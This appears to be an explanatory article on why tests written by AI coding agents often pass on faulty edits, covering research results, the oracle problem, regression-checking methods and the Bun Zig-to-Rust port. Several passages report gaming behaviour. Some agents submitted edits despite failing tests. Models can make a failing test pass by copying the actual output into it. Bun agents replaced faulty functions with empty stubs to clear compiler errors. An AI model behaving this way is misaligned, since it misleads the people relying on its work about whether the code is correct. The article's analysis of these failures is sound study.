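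BOBA also leaves out the tests for earlier requests, which developers normally keep in a project so that the next person can run them. Cuadron and Gupta kept those tests in a variant of their comparison. For the two models with reliable results, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, success on the next request rose by 4 to 5 points on both the agents' code and the developers' code. Some of that gain may have come from names in the tests that helped the models guess what the next hidden tests would expect.

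## Why can tests written by a model pass on a broken edit?

The agents in BOBA ran tests before 97% of their submissions (Cuadron and Gupta) but still left most of their mistakes in place. A test catches damage only if it runs the damaged part of the program, checks a result that the damage affects, and expects the right value.

### One mistake, four tests

The tax program from the earlier example shows how a test can fail at each of these. An agent had to raise the rate for transport to 0.12, but its edit landed one line too high and overwrote the check for transport:

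```
def rate(category):
    if category == "Books":
        return 0.05
        return 0.12
        return 0.10
    return 0.20
```

Transport now gets 0.20, the rate for everything else. The table shows the results of four tests on this program and on a correct one.

| Test | Damaged program | Correct program |
|---|---|---|
| `rate("Books") == 0.05` | passes | passes |
| `rate("Transport") > 0` | passes | passes |
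| `rate("Transport") == 0.20` | passes | fails |
| `rate("Transport") == 0.12` | fails | passes |

With "Books", the function stops at its first `return`, so the test never reaches the line that now sets the rate for transport. Programmers look for such gaps by measuring coverage, the share of a program's lines that run during the tests. GPT-5.6 left a similar gap in its checks on the cleo project. It tested the three decorators only in combination, so it never ran the case it had broken, a decorator used alone.

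The test for a rate above zero does run the faulty line, but almost any rate would pass. Programmers find loose checks like this with mutation testing, in which they plant small faults and count how many the tests detect.

The test that expects 0.20 would do well on both measures, because it runs the faulty line and would fail if a planted fault changed 0.20 to 0.25. But 0.20 is the wrong rate for transport, so this test passes on the damaged program and will fail once someone repairs it. Only the test that expects 0.12 reveals the mistake. Its author had to take that number from the request, because the damaged program never returns it.

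### Where the expected result comes from

A tool can find good test inputs by running the program and recording which lines each input reaches. Determining the expected result for each input, known as the oracle problem, is hard to automate because running a program shows only what it does, not what it should do.

Older test generators are built to treat the program's current behavior as correct. EvoSuite, a tool for Java, writes tests that check that the program still does whatever it did when they were generated. These tests can catch later changes, but they can't find a wrong result in the version they came from. If somebody runs the tool just after a broken edit, the tests will check for the broken behavior and pass.

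A language model could do better, because it also reads names, comments and descriptions that hint at what the programmer wanted. Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024) tested this with four models and code from 24 Java projects in *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*. They showed a model a method, a test and a correct assertion (the line of a test that states the expected result), and asked whether the assertion was correct. They also asked this after planting faults in the methods, when the answer should still have been yes because the assertion was still correct. The table shows how often each model accepted the correct assertion when it could see the whole class.

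| Model | Correct code | Faulty code |
|---|---|---|
| Codestral | 80.6% | 72.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.3% | 46.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 55.2% | 39.0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 44.3% | 37.2% |

All four models accepted fewer correct assertions when the code was faulty, which suggests that they judged assertions partly by what the code did. But they also rejected more of the wrong assertions (DeepSeek V3 went from 81% to 96%), so some of the drop may have occurred because the faults made them more likely to reject any assertion.

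Names also affected accuracy. Developers often name tests after the intended result, as in `shouldThrowForExistingPath`. When the researchers replaced such names with `test0` and `var0`, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell by 13 to 15 percentage points. The original names had provided information about the right answer that didn't depend on the code being correct.

These models are old, but newer work describes the same problem. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) describes a Java function that compares two pieces of text. The correct version handles one case by calling `regionMatches`, while a faulty version calls `equals` directly. A model wrote a test that expects "true" in that case when given the correct version, and one that expects "false" when given the faulty version.

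### Tests that enforce a fault

In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (October 2026), Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis measured how often this happens in large projects. They used 145 pull requests (sets of changes that developers propose for a project) from SciPy, a library for scientific computing; Qiskit, IBM's software for quantum computing; and pandas, a library for data analysis.

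The researchers treated the code after each pull request as correct and made 60,780 small changes to it, such as swapping an arithmetic operator or altering a constant. They discarded every change that the project's own tests caught, since a developer would have noticed those before accepting the pull request. Some of the remaining changes made no difference to what the program did. To remove these, the researchers showed a model the original and altered functions and kept a change only if the model could write a test that distinguished them within eight attempts. This left about 17,500 faults.

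For each fault, Claude Haiku 4.5 received the code before the pull request, the faulty code and the diff between them, but never the correct version. It wrote a test for the lines that the pull request had changed, and could revise the test for up to six rounds until it passed on the faulty code. The researchers then ran each test on both the faulty and correct versions and sorted the tests into four classes.

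| Class | Faulty code | Correct code | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault-revealing | fails | passes | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Fault-enforcing | passes | fails | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Weak | passes | passes | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Invalid | fails | fails | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

In the tax example, the test that expects 0.20 is fault-enforcing, while the "Books" test and the test for a rate above zero are weak. In the three projects, fault-enforcing tests were 3.5 to 6.5 times as common as fault-revealing ones. In 92 of the 145 pull requests, at least one planted fault led to a fault-enforcing test.

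In one SciPy function, the planted fault reversed a check for a missing optimizer, so calling the function with its default settings caused an error. The model wrote a test that expects this error. A person would probably have found it odd for a function to fail with its default settings. Between 37% and 57% of the fault-enforcing tests expected an error, compared with 3% to 9% of the fault-revealing ones. Even without the tests that expected errors, there were 2.6 to 4.3 times as many fault-enforcing tests as fault-revealing ones.

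### What happens when a tool discards failing tests

Most test generators would also have thrown away the few tests that revealed a fault, because they accept a test only if it passes on the current code, and revise or discard the rest. A test that reveals a fault fails on the faulty code, so this rule removes every such test. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025), a survey, also warns that this kind of filtering can discard tests that expose defects.

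Charoosaei and colleagues kept the failing tests so that they could count them. If they had discarded those tests, as is usual, 11% of the remaining tests in Qiskit, 21% in SciPy and 29% in pandas would have enforced the fault, and none would have revealed it.

The rule exists because most failing tests are wrong. In this study, there were six to eight invalid tests for every one that revealed a fault. Discarding every failing test saves developers from investigating the invalid ones, but it also means that a generated test can never reveal a fault in the code it was based on.

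The revision rounds may make this worse. When a test fails, the model receives the output and can make the test pass by replacing the expected value with the actual one. The study doesn't distinguish tests changed in this way from tests whose expected value was wrong from the start. A coding agent that repairs its tests after an edit could make the same substitution.

### How long such tests last

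The researchers then carried 2,480 fault-enforcing tests and their faults forward through up to 49 later pull requests. By the end, 83% to 91% of the tests still passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code. Nearly all the others dropped out because developers had rewritten the code that contained the fault. Only seven, all in pandas, came to detect their fault, each because later changes to the project made the faulty code crash.

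The researchers replanted each fault at every step, and nobody tried to fix it. The results therefore show how rarely such a test stops enforcing its fault by chance, not how long a real bug would last. The projects' own tests later caught 36% of the faults in SciPy, 8% in pandas and 6% in Qiskit.

In another experiment, which they called a deliberately adverse stress test, the researchers put up to 24 faults into one codebase, each with a test that enforced it. The other faults stopped a test from accepting its own fault in at most 0.4% of runs, so damage from several edits is unlikely to expose a wrong test by accident.

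A fault-enforcing test does the most harm when somebody fixes the bug. The repaired program fails the test, and the failure looks the same as a regression, so a developer has to work out whether the repair or the test is wrong. An agent told to keep every test passing might put the fault back.

### How far the planted faults can be trusted

The 8% to 17% figure applies only to tests for code that is already faulty. A test for correct code can't enforce a fault, so the share among all generated tests would be lower. How much lower depends on how many edits are broken.

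The faults had all escaped the project's own tests, which excludes the more obvious damage that those tests catch. A model also had to be able to detect each fault when it saw the correct version, which excludes the subtlest ones. Charoosaei and colleagues think the share of fault-revealing tests is probably too high for this reason, and they noticed that many of those tests had caught obvious and unrealistic faults.

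Flipping an operator is also a poor imitation of the errors a model makes when it misunderstands a request. The study's task was harder than a coding agent's because Claude Haiku 4.5 had no written request to compare the code with, but easier because the model was testing somebody else's mistake rather than its own. The study used only this one fairly small model, and the rates varied a lot between pull requests. For SciPy, the 95% interval for fault-enforcing tests runs from 8% to 26%.

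### What a passing run is worth

In BOBA, Cuadron and Gupta compared the results of agents' tests of their own edits with those of hidden tests, across 55,487 submissions by ten models. Overall, 8.6% of submissions failed the hidden tests, as did 8.3% of those that followed a passing test run by the agent.

A likelihood ratio can measure the value of a passing run. It is how often a pass occurs before a faulty submission divided by how often it occurs before a correct one. A ratio of 1 means the pass carries no information, and a ratio of 0.1 means it reduces the odds of a fault to a tenth of what they were. The odds of a fault were 0.086/0.914, or 0.094, over all submissions and 0.083/0.917, or 0.091, after a passing run, so the likelihood ratio was about 0.96.

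According to the study, 59% of the faulty submissions followed a clean test run. Based on its other figures, so did about 61% of the correct ones. Knowing only that an agent's tests passed therefore tells you almost nothing about whether the edit is correct.

Testing can be useful even when faulty edits pass, because agents repair their code until the tests pass. Suppose an agent breaks something in 30 of 100 edits, and its tests catch 21 of those mistakes, which it then fixes. All 100 submissions pass the tests, but 9 are still faulty. The tests have removed 70% of the mistakes, although the passing results can't be used to tell which 9 submissions are faulty. To measure how much testing helps, researchers would have to compare agents that can run tests with agents that can't.

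Agents may also test more when a request is hard. In a smaller sample from earlier runs, Cuadron and Gupta found that agents had written a test file for 22% of 300 faulty submissions but only 10% of 300 correct ones. Writing a test surely didn't cause the mistakes, so the faulty submissions were probably for harder requests. That would make passing runs look less valuable than they are.

In at least 43 of the 300 faulty submissions, the agent had seen one of the grader's failing tests fail in its own runs, and submitted anyway even though the last result shown for that test was still a failure. The records, which are incomplete, contain no such warning for most of the other mistakes.

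A passing run is even weaker evidence that an edit is correct when the agent that made the edit may also change the tests, because the agent can turn a failure into a pass by altering the expected result.

### When the code and the test share a misunderstanding

If reading faulty code misleads a model, hiding the code should help. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, tried this with mistakes that models had made themselves. They had five models write ten solutions to each task in three collections of Python exercises. They excluded solutions that crashed or failed more than half of the reference tests, then kept, for each task, the faulty solution that failed the fewest.

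The models then wrote tests, and a fault counted as detected if a test failed on the faulty solution and passed on a correct one. A model detected about 14% of the faults when it wrote its tests in the same conversation as the faulty code, and 25% when it saw only the task description in a new conversation.

Adding the description to the code raised fault detection by only 1.9 percentage points, so the models seem to have relied mostly on the code once they had it. Even when told to reason step by step or to question their own tests, models with the code detected fewer faults than models with only the description. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests when it had the code and questioned its work, compared with 4,374 from the description alone, but the larger set detected fewer faults.

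Tests written from the description alone detected the most faults, probably because their expected results were better. Coverage doesn't explain the difference, because tests of both kinds ran 95% to 99% of the lines. The researchers also counted how often a test's input made the faulty and correct programs behave differently, whatever result the test expected. Tests written from the description alone often had the lowest count, so better inputs are unlikely to explain their advantage.

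Even so, these tests missed three quarters of the faults. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) similarly reports that tests detected at most about 30% of the faults in model-written code, even when models were given inputs known to trigger the faults and explicit descriptions of the intended behaviour. Because the models already had the right inputs, much of the remaining difficulty must have been in working out the correct result for each one.

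One likely reason is that the model misreads the request the same way when it writes the code and when it writes the test. If a request specifies "between 1 and 10" but not whether 10 counts, a model that leaves out 10 in the code may well leave it out in the test.

### Why error rates can't simply be multiplied

The chance that code and its test are both wrong equals the product of their error rates only if their errors are independent. If each is wrong 5% of the time, that product is 0.25%.

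Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, examined this assumption for systems that run several versions of the same program as a safeguard. Their key idea was that some inputs are harder than others. The same reasoning applies to tasks. Let θ(x) be the chance that a fresh attempt at task x goes wrong, and let E stand for the average over all tasks. A single attempt then goes wrong with probability E[θ]. On task x, two separate attempts both go wrong with probability θ(x)², so over all tasks:

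P(both wrong) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The joint error rate is the mean of θ², which exceeds the square of the mean of θ by Var(θ), the variance in difficulty between tasks. This variance is zero only if every task is equally hard, so multiplying the average error rates is correct only in that case.

Suppose a model never makes a mistake on 900 of 1,000 tasks but gets each of the other 100 wrong half the time. It makes 50 mistakes on average, an error rate of 5%. Two attempts both go wrong on a quarter of the hard tasks, which is 25 tasks, or 2.5% of the total. If the mistakes were independent, that figure would be 0.25%. When the code from the first attempt is wrong, the second attempt has a 50% chance of being wrong too, not 5%.

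A test passes on faulty code only if it expects the same wrong answer that the code returns. If the code returns 0.20 and the test expects 0.15, the test fails and the agent at least receives a signal that something is wrong. The 2.5% is therefore an upper limit on the mistakes that go unnoticed in this example. The real figure is close to that limit when there are only two possible answers, such as true and false, or when an unclear request leads most attempts to the same wrong answer.

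The formula also assumes that the model makes the second attempt without seeing the first. If the model reads the faulty code before it writes the test, that assumption fails, and the joint error rate can be even higher. The drop in detection from 25% to 14% is consistent with this.

A test written by a different model helps to the extent that the two models find different tasks hard. In the example, suppose the other model also finds 100 tasks hard, but only 50 of them are the same ones. Both models would then go wrong on 12.5 tasks on average, or 1.25%, which is half the earlier rate but still five times the rate expected if their errors were independent.

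*The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* analyses how debugging two versions of a program makes each more reliable but may also make them more alike. Similarly, an agent that revises its code and its tests until they match may remove the disagreement that would have exposed a mistake.

### Do separate programmers and models make the same mistakes?

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson used human programmers to test the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) describes the experiment. Without communicating, 27 programmers at two universities each wrote their own version of a program that decides from a set of radar points whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs and found that they failed together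 far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Many of the shared failures came from the same few geometric calculations.

Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with coding agents, using the original specification. They paired 23 models with three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 programs passed an initial test on 200 inputs. Of those 48, 27 never failed on a million random inputs. But there were 429 inputs on which two or more programs failed, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

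The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but if the points lie almost in a line, a much smaller circle can contain them. Agents from different companies made this mistake in all three languages. Of the 146 pairs of faulty programs in different languages, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

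When the researchers grouped the programs in threes and took the majority answer, the average number of failures still fell from 387 per million inputs to 131. More than half of the original average came from one very faulty program, which the other two in a group could outvote. Voting couldn't remove a mistake that two of the three shared, and the worst groups still failed on 419 inputs.

That experiment used only one specification. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested twelve models on 224 programming problems in five languages. Taking the majority answer of five programs raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from the same model, they achieved less than 30% of the expected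 gain. Changing the model helped much more than changing the prompt's wording or the language.

Both studies compared programs with other programs, so they are only indirect evidence about tests. A test writer has to work out the right answer for only a few inputs, which can be easier than writing code that handles all of them. But a test writer who misunderstands the task in the same way as the programmer will expect the same wrong answer, even for a simple input.

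Models also tend to fail at the same requests on longer projects. When two models both failed somewhere in one of BOBA's chains, their first failures came at the same request in 44.6% of cases, compared with 5.4% if the positions had been independent. Some of this overlap may come from flawed hidden tests, which would fail every model at the same request. The rest suggests that a second model's test would often be least reliable on the requests the first model gets wrong.

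## When does a passing generated test count as evidence?

When a test checks behavior that an edit should preserve, the old version of the program already returns the expected results, so nobody has to work them out. A model can't get them wrong by misreading the request or by trusting faulty new code.

Let f be the program before the edit, g the program after it, and C the set of inputs whose results the request is meant to change. The edit preserves everything else if g(x) = f(x) for every input x outside C. A test that takes its expected output from f checks this for one input. If the expected output comes from g instead, the test only compares g(x) with itself, so it passes whatever the edit did.

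A tool like EvoSuite generates tests that record what the code currently does, so they can't find a wrong result in that version. They can show that an edit changed the code's behaviour if a programmer generates them from the old version and runs them on the new one. The old behaviour doesn't have to be correct, since the request was to leave it unchanged.

### Comparing the old version with the new one

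In the earlier tax program example, the owner wants to raise the transport rate from 0.10 to 0.12. The owner's script first generates inputs, using every category in the ledger plus a few odd ones, such as a name in lower case. It runs the old program on each input and stores the results. After the agent makes the edit, the script runs the new program on the same inputs and lists every difference. Somebody then sorts the differences into intended and unintended.

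Suppose the agent raised the rate but also made the function ignore capital letters, which nobody had asked for.

| Input | Old rate | New rate | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Books" | 0.05 | 0.05 | No change |
| "Transport" | 0.10 | 0.12 | Intended |
| "Rent" | 0.20 | 0.20 | No change |
| "books" | 0.20 | 0.05 | Unintended |

The new rate for "books" may well be an improvement, but it changes the tax on existing rows, so the owner should decide. A test recorded after the edit would have accepted 0.05.

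The old version isn't enough to tell intended differences from mistakes. The misplaced edit from earlier changes the transport rate from 0.10 to 0.20, so the script reports a difference where the owner expects one. The correct new rate, 0.12, appears only in the request.

An earlier edit may already have damaged the file, so the safest reference is the last version somebody checked, which isn't always the most recent.

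Programmers call tests recorded in this way characterization tests. Michael Feathers popularized the name in his 2004 book *Working Effectively with Legacy Code*, about old programs that have few or no tests. Differential testing means running two programs on the same inputs and comparing the results. William McKeeman, who described it in 1998, ran randomly generated C programs through several compilers and investigated whenever the results differed. Differential testing can keep trying new inputs but needs both programs, while a characterization test still works after the old program is gone.

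### Where the comparison breaks down

Some programs give different output each time they run, for example because they print the date or shuffle a list. A script can detect this by running the old version twice, since any difference between those two runs can't come from the edit. The programmer can then hold the clock and the random numbers constant, or tell the script to ignore the parts that vary. But a script that ignores every date to avoid a "printed on" line will also miss a changed payment date.

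The script compares only what it records. If it records only the numbers a function returns, it won't detect that the function now writes to the wrong file or uses ten times as much memory. It also can't run the old tests if the edit changes how other code must call the function.

The comparison also misses faults that were already in the old program. If the old program charged the wrong rate for rent, the recorded test checks for that rate and fails once somebody corrects it, just as a fault-enforcing test would. Programmers can reduce this problem by deleting the recorded tests once they have accepted the edit, or by labelling them as unverified records of past behaviour.

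### Expected results from outside the program

For inputs inside C, the expected result has to come from somewhere else. The most obvious source is the written request.

*From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (Ma and Eistv, 2026) tested this on ten real bugs from one Java library. The bugs came from Defects4J, a collection that keeps each program's code from before and after its repair. For each bug, the researchers studied the repair and described the correct behaviour in plain language. Five models received this description and the function's basic outline, but not its code, and each wrote a small program to calculate the expected result for any input. The table shows how often these results matched the researchers' reading of the requirement and how often they matched the real program.

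| Model | Matched the requirement | Matched the program |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 88.9% | 85.9% |
| Llama-3 | 87.0% | 84.6% |
| Qwen-3 | 83.8% | 80.8% |
| Gemma-3n | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 66.2% | 64.4% |

On average, four of the five models matched the requirement more closely than they matched the program, as one would hope, since they had never seen the code. Results varied widely between bugs. Every model was completely right about a bug involving time zones, but none did well on one that involved choosing a number type by counting digits.

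Even 89% accuracy would cause many false alarms. If each expected result were right 89% of the time, independently of the others, a set of 20 would be entirely right only about 10% of the time, so most correct edits would fail at least one test. The errors cluster in certain bugs, so the actual share of entirely correct sets should be higher. Ma and Eistv call their study a pilot, and the researchers could see the repair when they wrote the requirements, which a user with a new request can't do.

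Another source is a general property, a statement that must hold for every input. For example, the owner knows that reordering the ledger's rows can't change the total, even if they don't know what the total should be. In property-based testing, a tool generates many inputs and looks for one that violates the property. Koen Claessen and John Hughes made the method popular with QuickCheck, a tool they published in 2000.

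Properties don't depend on recorded output, but they are often loose. The misplaced edit satisfies the property that every category has a rate between 0 and 1. It would violate the tighter property that transport is taxed at less than the standard rate, but someone would have to think of testing for that.

### Tests that fail first and then pass

A programmer can also check the requested change as graders of coding agents do, with a fail-to-pass test, which must fail on the old version and pass on the new one. Requiring the failure rules out tests that would pass with or without the change, such as one that only checks that a rate is above zero.

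Failing on the old code and passing on the new code doesn't prove that a test expects the right result. A test that expects 0.20 for transport fails on the old program, which returns 0.10, and passes on the damaged one. This is probably the usual pattern for fault-enforcing tests. In 99.8% of the cases that Charoosaei and colleagues could compare, the faulty behaviour the test accepted was new in the pull request. Nearly all of those tests should therefore have failed on the old code and passed on the faulty code.

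A passing test is good evidence if someone wrote down the expected value, such as 0.12, before the edit existed, unless that person or model misread the request. Nobody can have copied the value from a program that hadn't been edited yet. A test of a new function is weaker evidence, since its failure on the old version shows only that the function didn't exist yet.

Writing such tests is hard for models. The best model that Soni and colleagues trained produced a working set of tests for 14.1% of 433 bug reports, up from 9.9% before training. These were older open models with at most 32 billion parameters, so newer ones should do better. The researchers also cite earlier work that found no correlation between a model's ability to fix a bug and its ability to write a test that reproduces it, so a model that edits well may still write poor tests.

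### How strong is a set of tests?

Coverage shows which lines the tests never run, but high coverage is weak evidence that the tests check the results. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that about half of the tests that detect planted faults don't run any additional lines. A tool that kept only tests that increased coverage would discard these tests.

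Mutation testing measures whether tests fail when mistakes are deliberately added to the code. Suppose two sets of tests each run every line of the original tax program. The loose set checks that the rate for books is exactly 0.05, but only that the rates for transport and rent are above zero. The recorded set checks the exact rate for all three.

| Planted fault | Loose set | Recorded set |
|---|---|---|
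| 0.05 becomes 0.06 | caught | caught |
| 0.10 becomes 0.11 | missed | caught |
| 0.20 becomes 0.21 | missed | caught |
| Check for "Books" reversed | caught | caught |
| Check for "Transport" reversed | missed | caught |

The mutation score is the share of planted faults that the tests catch, so the loose set scores 40% and the recorded set 100%. A set recorded from a damaged program, like the earlier test that expected 0.20 for transport, could also score 100%.

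In the study by Charoosaei and colleagues, the projects' own tests caught 58.6% of the planted changes in SciPy, 54.0% in Qiskit and 16.0% in pandas. Those figures count planted changes that had no effect as misses. The scores rise to 78%, 74% and 21% if they count only planted changes that at least one test detected, including tests written by a model. The true scores probably lie between the two sets of figures. The researchers picked pull requests whose changes the existing tests didn't fully cover, so the projects as a whole may score higher.

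### How many inputs are enough?

Suppose an edit changes the results for a share p of the inputs whose results should have stayed the same, and a script compares the old and new versions on n of those inputs, drawn independently at random. Each comparison misses the damage with probability 1 − p, so all of them miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Inputs affected | 100 comparisons | 300 comparisons | 10,000 comparisons |
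|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 5% | under 0.001% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 74% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 97% | 37% |

The script needs about 3/p comparisons to reduce the chance of missing a fault to 5%, where p is the fraction of inputs that trigger the fault. That is 300 comparisons for a fault on 1% of inputs and 30,000 for a fault on 0.01%. A program can make thousands of comparisons with little effort, but only because the old version supplies the expected answers.

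The formula also gives the strength of the evidence from a passing result. If a correct edit always passes, the likelihood ratio is the chance that the tests miss a fault. For a fault that affects 1% of inputs, the ratio is 0.05 after 300 comparisons. The agents' own test runs in BOBA had a ratio of about 0.96. Tests recorded from the edited program have a ratio of 1, so passing them is no evidence that the edit is correct.

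Suppose one edit in ten damages a program, and the damage always affects 1% of inputs. After 100 clean comparisons, the chance that the edit damaged the program falls from 10% to 3.9%, and after 300 it falls to 0.5%. In practice, some faults affect far fewer inputs, and those are the ones that remain after a clean run.

The value of p depends on how the script draws its inputs. Random nine-letter strings would almost never spell "Transport", so millions of them could miss a fault in that rate. But 31 of the ledger's 400 rows are transport payments, and 38 rows drawn at random would include at least one 95% of the time. Real data lacks other cases, such as a category nobody has used yet.

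### Tests made from the old version at Meta

Meta has used the old version of the code as a reference on systems with hundreds of millions of lines. One of its tools, ACH, plants faults in a program and has a language model write tests that pass on the original and fail on the faulty copy. The tests stay in the project to catch later regressions, and each has already caught at least one planted fault.

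Becker and colleagues describe a newer approach that writes tests for one change just after an engineer submits it. These tests must pass on the old code and fail on the new code. The simpler of the two methods the team tried, called "dodgy diff", treats the change as a planted fault and has a model write tests that distinguish the old code from the new.

The other method starts from the purpose of the change. A model reads the code and the change's title and summary, then lists ways an attempt at the change could go wrong. For each risk, the system builds a faulty copy of the old code and writes a test that passes on the old code and fails on that copy. It then runs these tests on the real change. The table compares both methods with tests that the company's older tools generated from the old code alone.

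| Method | Changes with at least one failing test |
|---|---|
| Old code only, aimed at planted faults | 1.6% |
| Old code only, no particular aim | 3.6% |
| Change treated as a fault | 4.0% |
| Risks inferred from the purpose | 7.9% |

A failing test shows only that behaviour changed, and most edits are meant to change behaviour. One research team sorted such failures with a mix of fixed rules and language models, which cut human review by about 70%. It also asked 41 engineers whether a difference was intended. Eight said it was a mistake, and four of those mistakes would have caused serious failures in production.

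Only eight of the 41 questions, about one in five, led to a real fault, and with so few cases the long-run share could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 34%. That rate may be acceptable, because the engineers needed only a few minutes to dismiss a false alarm. The system ran only on changes that another tool had flagged as high-risk, so the share would probably be lower for ordinary changes. These results also don't show how many faulty changes the tests missed.

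### The Bun port

A port moves a program to another programming language without changing what it does, so the task is almost entirely to preserve existing behavior. In May 2026, Jarred Sumner used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to port Bun, which runs JavaScript code, from Zig to Rust. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how up to 64 copies of the model did the work in 11 days for about $165,000.

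Bun's tests were unusually suitable for this. They existed before the new code, so it couldn't influence their expected results. They were also written in TypeScript and ran Bun from the outside, so the same tests worked on both versions. On one Linux system, 60,624 tests made about 1.39 million checks. Sumner reports that nobody skipped or deleted any tests, and he confirmed by hand that they were running.

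Before the tests ran, two more copies of the model reviewed each piece of new code, with instructions to find reasons it was wrong. They caught several mistakes that the compiler had accepted, including one that released the same memory twice. The compiler then reported about 16,000 errors. Some agents dealt with these by replacing the faulty functions with empty ones, until Sumner changed their instructions.

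When the full test suite first ran on Bun's build servers, 972 test files failed. Two days later the number was down to 23. Sumner merged the port on 14 May, after every test had passed on all six types of computer that Bun supports.

By July, users and developers had found 19 regressions, all of which the team has fixed. The table shows the four that Sumner explains in detail.

| What broke | Cause | What a test would have needed |
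|---|---|---|
| Live reloading of some React pages | Rust removes a certain kind of check from release builds, and this one contained a necessary step | That feature in a release build |
| Some text files with an odd number of bytes | The old code ignored the last byte, while the new code crashed | A UTF-16 file of odd length |
| Very large projects | The list of file names could hold 270,272 entries instead of 8.4 million | More names than that |
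| Package names in a menu | Colour codes were handled too late, so "oxfmt" appeared as "oxfmtr" | The exact text on the screen |

The crash on odd-length files shows how much the choice of inputs matters. It occurred only when the file began with a two-byte marker for the UTF-16 text format. If a script generated files with that marker and random lengths, half of them would trigger the crash, and ten comparisons with the old Bun would miss it only 0.1% of the time. With completely random bytes, only about one file in 131,000 would trigger it, and even 300 comparisons would almost certainly miss it.

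The file-name problem also involved an old counting mistake in the Zig code, which could make it write just past the end of a list. On Mac and Linux, nothing checked for this. The port copied the mistake, but Rust checks for such writes, so Bun crashed once the smaller limit made it possible to trigger the mistake.

Some tests failed because the new version was better. One checked that Bun reported an error when it read a settings file with 25,000 levels of nesting, because the old version ran out of call-stack memory. The Rust version needed less of that memory and read the file without an error. Somebody had to decide that this difference was acceptable, because the test failure showed only that the behavior had changed.

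### Was the test suite good enough?

In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely names an extremely robust test suite as a condition for repeating Bun's port from Zig to Rust, "so when the test suite passes, you know it works". Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, disagrees that the suite was enough. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) points out that the same tests had missed the many bugs Sumner gave as his reason for leaving Zig, and asks why anyone should trust them on a million new lines.

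Kelley is right that a passing suite doesn't show that a program works, and this suite missed all 19 known regressions. But many of the old bugs were memory errors, such as using memory after releasing it, which often appear only with unusual timing or after a long run. Rust's compiler rejects many of these errors, so the port didn't rely on the tests alone to prevent them. The tests served the narrower purpose of checking whether Bun still behaved as before, and they worked well for that, given 19 known regressions in a change of about a million lines.

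That count comes from Sumner, who works for Anthropic, the company that makes the model, and it includes only what people had noticed by July. Kelley isn't neutral either, because he has fallen out with Sumner. Sumner says the team had been testing the old version with random inputs around the clock, while Kelley says the team told him it wasn't doing any such testing.

Evidence from outside the team is limited but mostly favourable. Prisma, a company that hosts other people's programs, ran the same script on both versions to check for a memory leak. The old version passed 900 MiB after about 96 rounds, while the Rust version peaked at roughly 118 MiB over 4,096 rounds. Willison (2026), in *Claude Code uses Bun written in Rust now*, found the names of 563 Rust source files in his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. This supports Sumner's statement that the agent already ran on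 the port. Sumner says hardly anyone noticed the switch.

Users who moved to the finished release did notice some differences. In November, エンジニアノート's *【JS・フロントエンド】Bun 1.3→1.4 移行ログ* (2026), a Japanese programmer's migration log, listed four things that worked in version 1.3.14 and broke in 1.4.4. One was a settings file that the old version accepted but the new one rejected as badly formatted. These four may not be porting mistakes, because version 1.4 contained many changes besides the port, and its release notes list some deliberate breaks.

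The team has since added checks whose expected results don't come from the old Bun. According to *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026), version 1.4 passes 1,517 more tests from the suite of Node.js, the program Bun aims to replace. The team also continuously runs Bun's parsers, the parts that read code and settings files, on random input. By July, 100 billion runs had led to about 15 proposed fixes.

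In October, the team added a type checker, which finds mistakes in TypeScript code before it runs. The checker is a port of Microsoft's and passes all 51,210 of the official tests. Sumner (2026), in *Bun v1.4.3*, says such tests "aren't enough" for a program this complex, so the team also compared the two checkers on 72 popular projects. Both had to report the same errors at the same line and column. The team deliberately misconfigured the projects first, for example by leaving out code that they depend on. A working project may have no errors to report, so a checker that never found any would still have matched Microsoft's.

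## What can a script check in a document that cannot be run?

A report has no outputs to compare, so a script has to compare the text itself. Each check computes something from the original and edited files, such as a list of the numbers in them, and requires the two results to match. A check that compares more of the text detects more damage but also rejects more harmless changes.

Suppose the owner of the ledger has a 40-page annual report with eight sections, twelve tables, and many cross-references and quotations. The owner asks a model to make section 5, on transport costs, shorter and easier to read without changing any facts. The section runs from page 18 to 22 and includes a table of quarterly costs: 12,400, 11,850, 13,200 and 12,900, with a total of 50,350. The report is a Markdown file, which marks headings with # signs. In the script, `old` is a copy from before the edit and `new`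 is the file the model returned.

### Text outside the section

The strongest check requires everything outside section 5 to be identical, byte for byte:

```
start = end of the line "## 5. Transport costs" in old
end   = start of the line "## 6. Staff" in old

require new begins with old[0 : start]
require new ends with old[end : ]
require length(new) >= start + (length(old) - end)
```

The last line stops the same piece of text from counting as both the end of the first part and the beginning of the second.

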